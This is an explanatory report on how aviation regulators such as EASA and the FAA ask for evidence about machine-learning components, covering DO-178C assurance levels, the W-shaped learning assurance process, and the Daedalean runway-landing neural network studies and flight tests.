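# Learning assurance: how aviation regulators ask for evidence about machine-learning components

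## How aviation approves software, and why a trained model does not fit

Learning assurance is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's name for the evidence it expects when part of an aviation system learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. The term covers planned actions that give justified confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the data and the training, and that the finished model will perform adequately on new inputs. Good test scores are not enough, because the company seeking approval also has to show how it chose its data, how it trained the model and why the measured performance should hold in service.

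Learning assurance grew out of development assurance, which regulators have applied to conventional aircraft software for decades. Both rely heavily on process evidence, meaning records of how people specified, built and checked a component, as distinct from measurements of how it performs. The alternative is black-box acceptance, in which a regulator approves a component on its measured outputs alone. Aviation regulators rejected this approach for critical software well before anyone proposed to fly a neural network, and their reasons still determine what evidence they ask for.

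### Who approves what

The applicant is the company seeking approval for a design, usually an aircraft maker or an equipment supplier. The regulator is EASA in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Regulators tend to write requirements that state a result and leave the method open. For example, Section 25.1309 of the US rules for large aeroplanes requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure.

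A second kind of document, the means of compliance, describes a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a requirement. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the means of compliance for section 25.1309. It is voluntary, so an applicant may propose another method. Either way, the applicant shows that the design complies, and the FAA then makes a finding that it does.

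Much of the technical detail comes from industry committees. RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly maintain the software standard. RTCA published the current edition as DO-178C in December 2011, and EUROCAE published it as ED-12C a month later. The standard has no legal force of its own and gets its authority from regulators' recognition. The FAA accepts it as one way to comply in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), provided that an applicant who chooses it follows it in all applicable respects. EASA also accepts it as one way to comply in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and allows an alternative if the applicant ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. In practice, few applicants use an alternative. Holloway's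 *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* reports that compliance with the previous edition had been the primary route to approval for about two decades.

### From severity to assurance level

What an applicant must do depends on how bad a failure could be. For example, if an autopilot that can land an aircraft in fog disconnects in cruise with a clear warning, the pilots take over and their workload rises slightly, so the failure condition is minor. If it pushes the nose down fifty feet above the runway, the crew has no time to react and people die, so the failure condition is catastrophic. The severity does not depend on whether the equipment is mandatory. The FAA points out that some mandatory equipment, such as transponders, may have only minor failure conditions, while optional autoflight systems may have catastrophic ones.

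Each severity class has a permitted probability per flight hour and, for software, an assurance level from A to E that determines how rigorously the software must be developed. The table shows the FAA's probabilities alongside the number of DO-178C objectives at each level. The objective counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by Rapita Systems, which makes software-testing tools.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
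|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or an overwhelmed crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or crew efficiency | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slightly more work | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
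| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates that British regulators made when they certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

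Engineers meet such numbers mainly through redundancy. If two autopilot computers each have a 10⁻⁵ chance of breaking down in a given hour, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of both breaking down in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Redundancy of this kind protects against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the program, because two computers running the same faulty code will go wrong together. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. A mistake in requirements, design or implementation is an error, which may cause a failure but does not itself count as one. Developers can catch errors in simple systems by testing exhaustively. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development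 assurance, which is more rigorous for systems whose failure would have more severe effects. Our autopilot's landing software falls under Level A because of the worst failure it could cause.

### What DO-178C asks of a developer

DO-178C lists objectives, describes activities that would satisfy them, and describes the evidence that shows they have been met. The FAA expects an applicant to satisfy every objective for the assigned level and to make the supporting records available on request. The applicant explains how it intends to do this in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification.

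Aviation software is developed in stages, starting from requirements. Suppose the autopilot's designers specify that the aircraft must begin its flare, the nose-up movement before touchdown, when its height falls below 50 feet and landing mode is on. The software team refines this into high-level requirements for the program, then into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, and then into source code. Reviewers check each stage against the one before.

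The team also keeps trace links between requirements, code and tests. A reviewer should be able to start from the flare requirement and find the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. The reviewer should also be able to trace any piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one could do something that nobody asked for.

Testers write test cases from the requirements, not from the code. For the flare, they would try heights just above and just below 50 feet, landing mode on and off, and invalid readings from the height sensor. They measure structural coverage only after running these tests. This is the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised. Any part the tests never reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

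The level determines how finely developers must measure coverage. Level C requires statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. For the flare rule, a single test with the aircraft low and landing mode on is enough. Level B adds decision coverage, so the rule must come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition false, and one with only the landing mode condition false. A real program has thousands of such decisions, so the higher levels require much more testing.

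Some objectives also require independence, which the software company Ansys defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. A companion standard, DO-330, governs tool qualification, which means showing that a tool can be trusted when a team relies on its output without otherwise checking it.

The table lists only nine fewer objectives for Level C than for Level A, but the number drops by more than half between Level C and Level D. Most of the objectives removed at Level D concern the inside of the software. At that level, the FAA does not count the design description and source code as part of the approved type design. Level D software is therefore treated much more like a black box than Level C software, although its developers still have to write requirements and test against them.

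None of the 71 objectives assigns the software a probability of failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The 10⁻⁹ figure that some tables print beside Level A is part of the analysis of the whole system, and DO-178C does not support the claim that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The software contributes a level and the accompanying records to that analysis.

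### Why testing alone cannot carry the most critical cases

An alternative would be to run the finished software long enough to measure its failure rate. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated what that would take in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated the program as a black box in which each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure. If the system processes K inputs an hour, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

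A formula for the length of a test follows directly. Suppose the software has run for t hours without failing. If its true failure rate were λ or worse, a clean run of that length would have had a probability of at most e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence wanted, and solving for t gives:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 99% confidence the numerator is about 4.6, so the autopilot software would have to run for about 4.6 billion hours, or some 525,000 years, without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For 10⁻⁵, the rate for major failure conditions, about 460,000 hours would be enough. A hundred test rigs could complete them in a little over six months.

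Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours, so the longer test would take about 46 times as many hours as the fleet would fly in those 30 years. They also reason that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for some period should give even odds that it will do so for the same period again. The observer would therefore need to watch a billion hours of failure-free running before giving even odds of another billion.

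Butler and Finelli examined the likely ways around the problem. One is to correct errors as they turn up and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, six corrections had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. Extrapolating that trend, they found that the program would reach the required range only after 23 corrections, and that finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote, in the hope that they will not fail together. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require the original test, which is impossibly long.

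All these calculations overstate what testing can show, because they assume that the tests resemble operation. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of the inputs in service, and a million simulated landings in clear air provide little evidence about a landing in fog. Testing must also start again, more or less, after every correction, since a repair can introduce a new error. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini granted that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulator is faithful and whether the test oracle, the mechanism that judges each output right or wrong, is correct.

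Strictly speaking, process evidence does not fill the gap. Littlewood and Strigini supposed that a development method had produced ultra-reliable software in every one of n past projects. Starting from ignorance, an observer should then put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes out of twenty, that is about 95%, far below the confidence that a billion-hour claim needs. They criticized the standard of the day, a predecessor of DO-178C. In their view, it required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that probability, allowed certification by other, insufficient means. Others concluded from the same arithmetic that the standard is right not to require proof of a number that nobody can demonstrate.

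The case for DO-178C rests on its record and on engineering judgement. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway note that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards are responsible for it. This weakness matters more for a new technology, because conventional avionics at least have decades of service by similar products built in similar ways, and that history does not automatically apply to a component built by a different method.

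### What changes when software learns from data

Suppose the autopilot must now find the runway with a camera. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle, so developers use supervised learning. They collect photographs and label each with the correct answer, such as the positions of the runway's corners. They then choose a model, typically a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The training program runs the photographs through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing it with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats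 this process many times.

Developers keep some photographs out of this loop. They use a validation set to compare versions and settings, and a test set for a final measurement on images that played no part in development. This measurement estimates generalisation, which is how well performance on the development data carries over to new data from the same conditions. A network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights to produce the trained model. Engineers then convert it into an inference model that runs on the aircraft's hardware.

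A frozen network is still software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. A team could apply DO-178C to the inference code and show that it multiplies and adds exactly as specified. But this would not show that the weights, which determine how the network finds the runway, are the right ones.

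The aviation industry formally set out the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE AIR6988 / EUROCAE ER-022), a 2021 report by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee assessed whether existing software, hardware and system standards are compatible with typical machine-learning development. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, give a fuller account of the difficulties, most of which arise because data take the place of requirements.

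Trace links connected the flare rule's requirement to a few lines of code, and a reviewer could compare the two. In the runway finder, a reviewer can trace the multiplication routine to a requirement that the software multiply, but no requirement specifies the value of any particular weight, and a reviewer can't tell what a weight contributes by reading it. Tracing code back to requirements exposes functions that nobody asked for in ordinary software, but it can't expose the ones a network has learned. For example, a network might have learned to rely on the parked aircraft that happened to stand beside most of the runways in its training photographs, and a reviewer could not discover this by reading the code.

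Structural coverage fails more strikingly. The flare rule needed three tests at Level A because its code branches, and different inputs take different paths. A neural network runs every image through essentially the same arithmetic, so every input exercises every unit. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. Developers could meet the objective with one photograph of a runway in sunshine and learn almost nothing from the test.

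Training data can also introduce errors. If the photographs include no wet runways at dusk, the network's behaviour on one is an accidental result of its training on other images. If the people labelling the images misplaced the corners of sloping runways, the network will have learned the mistake. These are development errors and can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, yet DO-178C has no objectives for judging whether a training set is complete or its labels are correct. The joint committee listed the sufficiency of training data among its concerns, along with the related difficulty of predicting and detecting unintended behaviour by conventional means. Converting the network to run on the aircraft's hardware can add further errors, because small differences between the training computer and the airborne one can shift the outputs.

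The committee was also concerned about how machine-learning components fit with the rest of the aircraft. Developers describe a trained model by statistics, such as the share of test images on which it misplaces the runway by more than some margin. Conventional software has no such figure, and the systems around it can assume that it meets its specification. Designers who connect the autopilot to a runway finder have to allow for output that will sometimes be wrong even when nothing has broken and the code contains no mistakes.

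More testing may help considerably at the lower levels. But at Level A, the arithmetic in the previous section applies equally to neural networks and hand-written code, and making tests resemble operation is, if anything, harder when the input is a camera image of the outside world. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the joint committee concluded that traditional development assurance cannot provide adequate confidence on its own, and the two bodies assigned it to develop a new standard. EASA extended the traditional method to cover data and training, in a development cycle it calls the W-shaped process. The mismatch is smallest at Level D, where most of the objectives that require examining the code no longer apply. At that level, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

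## The EASA and Daedalean studies of a neural network for landing

EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance in two joint research projects. Daedalean is a Zurich company founded in 2016 to develop a fully autonomous autopilot. Both projects were Innovation Partnership Contracts, not applications for approval. These contracts give a company access to EASA's expertise and let EASA study a technology before having to regulate it.

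The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a report whose main example is a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. EASA called the report a first major step in defining learning assurance, but noted that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents its results. The 2024 version adds an appendix on graphics processors. Aviation Today (2021) reported the original publication on May 21, 2021.

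Daedalean then worked with the FAA to apply the method to its landing system and test the system in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail.

### From camera image to runway position

The system guides a light aircraft from about 3.7 km to about 560 m before the start of the runway, in daylight and with at least 4 km of visibility. It does not cover the touchdown.

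A camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A neural network called the detector draws a box around each runway it finds in an image. Conventional software then links the boxes from image to image, so that it can keep track of a runway even if the detector misses it in one image. Once the pilot has selected a runway or the flight plan has specified one, the software cuts out the area around it and rescales it to 128 × 128 pixels.

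A second network, the extractor, turns this small picture into six numbers. An aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway also have six components, so six suitable measurements are enough to recover them. Daedalean used the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued into the distance, instead of the runway's corners. Trees can hide a corner, and a small error in locating one can cause a large error in altitude. Two of the six numbers give the vanishing point's position, three are angles, and the last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway.

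Conventional software does the remaining geometry. A single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database. If the database width is 5% too small, the calculated distance and altitude will both be 5% too small. The angle of descent depends on their ratio, so it stays correct.

The extractor also estimates its own error. It consists of four networks of the same design that Daedalean trained from different random starting weights. For each of the six numbers, network i gives an estimate μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², which expresses how far off the estimate is likely to be. The system averages the four estimates to get μ̄ and combines the variances like this:

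combined variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is large when the image is hard to measure, for example because the runway is far away. The second is large when the four networks disagree, which they tend to do on images unlike those in their training data. A monitor can therefore reject an image when the combined variance is too high. Other monitors check simpler properties, such as brightness and contrast.

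Finally, a Kalman filter smooths the calculated positions over time. For each new image, it predicts the aircraft's position from its earlier motion and then shifts the prediction towards the new measurement. The shift is larger when the extractor's estimated uncertainty is small, so a network that underestimates its errors will have too much influence on the result.

### Why the development cycle became a W

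Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each item, the team builds the item at the bottom, and the right side goes back up through verification at each level. EASA and Daedalean kept the top of the V and replaced the bottom with steps for data and training, which added a second V and made the diagram a W.

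The process begins with requirements management. Some of the landing system's requirements, such as running the network in under 5 milliseconds, apply to ordinary software, and the team can handle these under DO-178C. Others specify the images on which the network must work, including limits on brightness, distance and angle of approach. Together, these image requirements describe the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the learned component must work.

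In data management, the team collects and labels images for training, validation and testing. The data must be complete, meaning they cover the whole ODD, and representative, meaning their distribution matches real operation. Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic images. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to label each photograph. Inspectors then checked a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch, without correcting individual labels. Every stored file carried a digital fingerprint of the files used to make it, so an auditor could trace a finished network back to the original flight recordings. This replaces some of the traceability that is lost when nobody can link a network's weights to requirements.

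During learning process management, before any training, the team chooses the candidate network designs, the loss function and the performance targets. Setting the targets in advance prevents developers from adjusting them to suit the results. During model training, the team trains and compares the candidates without access to the test set. During learning process verification, at the middle peak of the W, the team measures the chosen model's performance on the test set and looks for patterns in its errors.

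A second V is necessary because the model verified at this peak differs from the one that runs on the aircraft. Daedalean trained its networks on graphics processors with TensorFlow, a general-purpose framework not certified for aircraft. An airborne version would probably run on a different kind of chip, and engineers may store its weights with fewer digits or remove some weights to make it faster. The team makes these changes during model implementation. In inference model verification, it checks that the converted model still performs as required and runs within its time and memory limits. The team then confirms that it used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements. Conventional requirements verification then completes the W.

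The first project had covered the differences between the training computer and the airborne one only briefly, so the second examined them closely. Its example combined a network that detects aircraft in camera images with conventional tracking software. Cima and colleagues also considered how to divide assurance levels between a network and the software around it, and which explanations of a network's behaviour would be useful. One might, for example, show developers that they had described the ODD incorrectly. They also corrected a misleading passage in the first report, clarifying that developers must not use the test set while training and selecting models.

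EASA later expanded the process into detailed objectives in its concept paper, which includes the landing system as a use case.

### From errors per image to failures per flight

The W-shaped process is meant to produce a performance guarantee as well as records. In slides on the first project, EASA described a guarantee of generalisation as crucial to learning assurance. Developers measure a network's error on their own images, then use a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit that holds with a stated probability, to estimate how much higher the error could be on new images from the same ODD. But a safety assessment requires the probability of a dangerous event during a flight, such as wrong guidance with no warning to the crew.

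A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so the camera takes 540 images. Suppose that each image has a probability p of a serious error, and that one such error is enough to cause wrong guidance. The probability of wrong guidance during the approach is then:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁴⁰ ≈ 540p

With one approach per flight hour, p would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure condition. By the formula that Butler and Finelli used, demonstrating this with 99% confidence would require about 250 million independent test images with no serious errors. At 20 seconds per image, one person would need nearly 700 working years to label them.

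The filter makes the target look much more achievable, because one bad image does not necessarily produce bad guidance. Suppose 5% of images are bad, but the filter fails only when six in a row are bad, which takes one second. This is a simplification, since a real Kalman filter has no such sharp cut-off. If errors in successive images are independent, the chance that six particular images are all bad is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A run of six would then occur in about 8 approaches per million, which meets the limit for a major failure condition.

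This result depends heavily on errors in successive images being independent. Suppose that 5% of images are still bad overall, but that each bad image has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A new run of bad images then begins at any given image with probability 0.05 × 0.5, and one run in 32 lasts at least six images. An approach would contain about 0.42 such runs on average, so roughly one approach in three would include a filter failure. A test that measured only the error rate per image would not distinguish the two cases, because the rate is 5% in both.

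Successive images are so similar that errors in them are unlikely to be independent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a randomly chosen validation image may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so they also held out whole approaches and whole runways. In their safety assessment, they examine the autocorrelation time of the errors, which is roughly how long an error continues to affect later ones.

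The results on different validation sets suggest that some errors last much longer than a second. The table shows the extractor's error in the distance from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. If the network estimated its uncertainty correctly, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
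|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Separate approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Separate approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Separate approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

These figures come from partway through training, so a fully trained network might do better. Even so, the median error was about eleven times larger on new runways than on random images from the training approaches, and the network's uncertainty estimates for the new runways were far too low. If some feature of a runway causes errors, it may do so throughout the approach. A filter cannot average away an error that all the images share, and it will give the erroneous estimates too much weight if their stated uncertainty is too low.

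Objects that resemble a runway can cause the same difficulty. Tracking software helps when a false detection appears in one image and vanishes in the next, but these objects may cause a false detection in every image.

Correlation between images also weakens the evidence for generalisation. The mathematical guarantee that Balduzzi and colleagues describe assumes that developers draw their images independently from the ODD. At 540 images per approach, however, 200,000 photographs amount to only about 370 approaches, at 14 airports. The number of airports may be the more relevant sample size for predicting performance at an unfamiliar airport.

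### The flight tests in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated the landing system on March 31, 2021, in an experimental Cessna 182. FAA staff were invited aboard to watch its output. The crew flew eighteen test approaches over two flights, some to runways in the training data and some to runways that were not. Daedalean compared the system's output with GPS, which it assumed to be accurate to about 10 metres.

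The first approach was to a runway with 25 approaches in the training data. The system began giving guidance about 3.5 km out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path measured by GPS for most of the descent. When the pilot deliberately made sharp turns on other approaches, the system lost track of the runway for a few seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues attributed this to the prototype computer, which could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

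Results on unfamiliar runways were mixed. At Vero Beach, the system worked on two of four approaches to one runway. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock onto the intended one. It reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance, which is much safer than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway. All three approaches to another unfamiliar runway there went well despite strong sun glare. On one of them, the system slightly underestimated distance and altitude because the runway width in the database was wrong, but the angle of descent stayed within 0.3 degrees. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

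The system also detected the runway later and later over successive evening approaches as the light faded, and on the final landing it did not detect it at all. That landing was well outside the system's permitted conditions, but the FAA pilots noted that they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it.

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. The flights showed that the design could work outside a laboratory, but eighteen approaches give little evidence about rare failures. Even eighteen perfect approaches would have shown only that the system fails on fewer than about 23% of approaches, at 99% confidence. The monitor for unfamiliar images was also switched off because Daedalean had not finished it.

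The larger gap is that Daedalean could not fully carry out the middle step of the W-shaped process, because that step requires a test set. Daedalean did not prepare a labelled one, citing the cost and the system's early stage of development, and used validation data instead. The study showed how a company could organise its work around the process and how the steps correspond to DO-178C objectives, but it did not produce a complete set of evidence for approval.

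One goal of the project was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules. Daedalean wrote the published report, and a notice at the front states that the findings are the authors' and do not constitute FAA policy, so the report does not give the FAA's answer. According to a company press release carried by AVweb (2022), the FAA made the report public on May 23, 2022.

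### Whether regulators have approved such a system

Daedalean intended to sell its technology in PilotEye, a camera-based product developed with the avionics maker Avidyne. On its website, Daedalean presented its reports with EASA and its study with the FAA as important preparation for certifying neural networks.

As of December 2026, the published studies of Daedalean's systems record no EASA or FAA approval of an airborne neural network for a safety-related function, and no certificate for PilotEye. They cannot rule out an approval elsewhere, since a regulator can certify a product without publishing a study of it. The FAA was still funding research into what the evidence should be for the most critical uses. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) concerns a learned system at Level A.

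## EASA's concept paper: the learning assurance process step by step

In December 2021, EASA published the first issue of its concept paper on machine learning, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which turned the W-shaped process into a list of numbered objectives. EASA had used findings from the two Daedalean studies in a draft it released for public consultation that April, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021). Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and covers systems with more authority.

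Neither issue is binding. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. The paper can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how an applicant will deal with an unusual design feature. Under most objectives, EASA lists "anticipated" means of compliance, methods it expects to accept once it has more experience. When it released Issue 02, EASA announced that a rulemaking task would turn the material into formal rules. It proposed rules in 2025 and drafted a third issue in 2026.

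### Where learning assurance fits

EASA groups its objectives into four building blocks. Trustworthiness analysis covers a description of the system, its safety and security assessments, and an ethics review. Every applicant has to complete this block in full. AI assurance covers learning assurance, explanations for engineers, and the recording of data in service. Human factors covers how the system works with its users. Safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability.

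EASA also sorts systems into AI levels by how much authority they have.

| AI level | Division of work | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | Visual landing guidance |
| 1B | The system suggests a decision, and the user decides and acts | Suggesting a radio frequency after listening to air traffic control |
| 2A | The system carries out predefined tasks under the user's oversight | Boeing's experimental automatic taxiing |
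| 2B | The system and the user share tasks and can reallocate them | An imaginary virtual co-pilot called Proxima |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person safeguards it | Outside Issue 02 |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Outside Issue 02 |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, since a system that only displays information can still be safety-critical. The assurance level determines whether the applicant must satisfy an objective, must do so with independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. Issue 02 applies only to models that developers freeze before approval, so it excludes models that keep learning in service. It also excludes models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions.

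The learning assurance part of Issue 02 contains 48 objectives for a supervised model trained from scratch. EASA illustrates them with Daedalean's landing system, drawing on its own first study with the company and on Balduzzi and colleagues. EASA uses the example, which it does not present as complete, to check that the objectives are practical. The system counts as Level 1A because it only shows guidance to the pilot. If a designer connected it to an autopilot, EASA would expect a higher AI level and want the safety assessment to consider more severe failures.

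### Requirements and the operational design domain

The applicant first writes a learning assurance plan (objective DA-01), the counterpart of the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The plan describes each step of the process and how the applicant proposes to meet every objective. For the landing system, the plan follows the W-shaped process.

The applicant then writes requirements for the AI/ML constituent (DA-02). EASA uses this term for a bounded group of hardware and software items that contains at least one trained model and the processing before and after it. In the landing system, the camera and the cockpit display are conventional, and the constituent sits in the image-processing subsystem between them. Its requirements must cover safety, security, function and interfaces, and state how the system will detect inputs outside its permitted conditions. EASA's example is weakest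 at this step, because EASA concedes that the studies did not explicitly capture complete requirements, although a real assessment would depend on them.

The operational domain describes the permitted conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) refines them for the constituent. Under DA-03, the applicant lists the ODD's parameters and traces them to the corresponding parameters in the operational domain, where these exist. For the landing system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather in the operational domain. The ODD adds brightness and contrast, which matter to a camera but would not appear in a description of the flight.

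An ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, for example if the network requires better weather than the rest of the system. The range of one parameter may also depend on another. An altitude of 150 metres is normal about three kilometres from the runway but far too high just before touchdown, so separate minimum and maximum values for altitude and distance would include many positions that no proper approach passes through.

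The applicant derives data quality requirements from the ODD (DA-04). These specify the accuracy and resolution of the data, how people should label it, how the team will trace its origin and protect it from corruption, and how independent the training and test data must be. For the runway images, a requirement might limit how far, in pixels, a labelled corner may lie from its true position. EASA says its example does not explicitly fulfil DA-04, so the landing studies offer only partial records here too.

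The applicant also records requirements for processing the data (DA-05) and a preliminary architecture (DA-06). Specialists then review everything, including whether the ODD has the right parameters and ranges (DA-07). Some requirements emerge only during development, such as a limit on image size that follows from the choice of network. The applicant must pass these to the safety assessors and show that it has checked their effects (DA-08 and DA-09). At the end of the W, the team verifies every requirement on the integrated system (DA-10).

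### Collecting, labelling and checking the data

Under DM-01, the applicant identifies its data sources and collects data that match the ODD. It may use outside suppliers and fill gaps with synthetic data. Daedalean collected its images with the same kind of source the system would use in operation, so that the network would not learn the peculiarities of a different camera.

The labels must then meet the data quality requirements (DM-02-SL, where SL stands for supervised learning). EASA allows people or software to do the labelling, and the applicant may outsource it. In the landing example, annotators marked the four corners of the runway in every image. The team inspected the labels in batches under the ISO 2859-1 standard and also compared them with other data. Sample size matters a great deal in these inspections. Suppose an inspector checks 50 labels at random and accepts the batch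 only if all 50 are correct. A batch with 5% of its labels wrong still has about an 8% chance of passing.

DM-03 to DM-05 cover data preparation. The applicant defines and documents every operation on the data, such as correcting errors, filling in missing values or removing outliers. The landing system's record lists the conversion of raw images to an ordinary colour format, the removal of irrelevant parts and any changes to colour, brightness or contrast. The team can repeat each operation and trace its result to the original image. DM-05 covers features that engineers calculate by hand from the data. EASA considers it irrelevant to the landing system because the network learns its own features from the pixels.

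DM-06 requires separate training, validation and test sets. For safety-related systems, EASA expects the test set to share no data with the other two, although it might tolerate some overlap for less critical systems. The landing example divides the data by runway and by landing because successive images are so similar.

EASA's example also has independent groups create the training and test sets, and developers have no access to the test set. This seems to describe what a full project would do. Balduzzi and colleagues had no labelled test set, so they could not produce the test results that EASA mentions at later steps.

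The hardest check is DM-07, which requires the applicant to verify that the data are accurate, traceable, complete and representative. For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data in each. If the team splits each of the landing system's eight parameters into five intervals, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, cells. Daedalean's roughly 230,000 photographs and synthetic images would leave at least 40% of them empty, even if no two images shared a cell. Many cells describe impossible situations, since distance and altitude largely determine the glide slope, but someone has to decide which cells the team may ignore. EASA accepts that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement.

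Representativeness concerns proportions, which statistical tests can check by comparing, for example, the distribution of altitudes in the data with the distribution expected in operation. These tests work less well for image content, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background. It therefore suggests a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that data come from the intended domain. The applicant tests whether it gives high probabilities for data from inside the domain and low probabilities for data from outside. The landing example uses a published method called ODIN for this purpose.

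Once the inference model has passed its tests on the aircraft's hardware, the applicant goes back to confirm that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate (DM-08). For the landing system, this includes using the network's behaviour to check that the team described the network's inputs correctly.

### Choosing and training the model

Before training, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets requirements for the training (LM-02). Under LM-02, the applicant records why it chose this kind of model and learning algorithm, which loss function it will use and how that function relates to the performance measures, how it will set the starting weights, and what performance it expects on each data set. For the landing system, the applicant records its reasons for choosing a convolutional network, a design suited to images, and for choosing the training settings.

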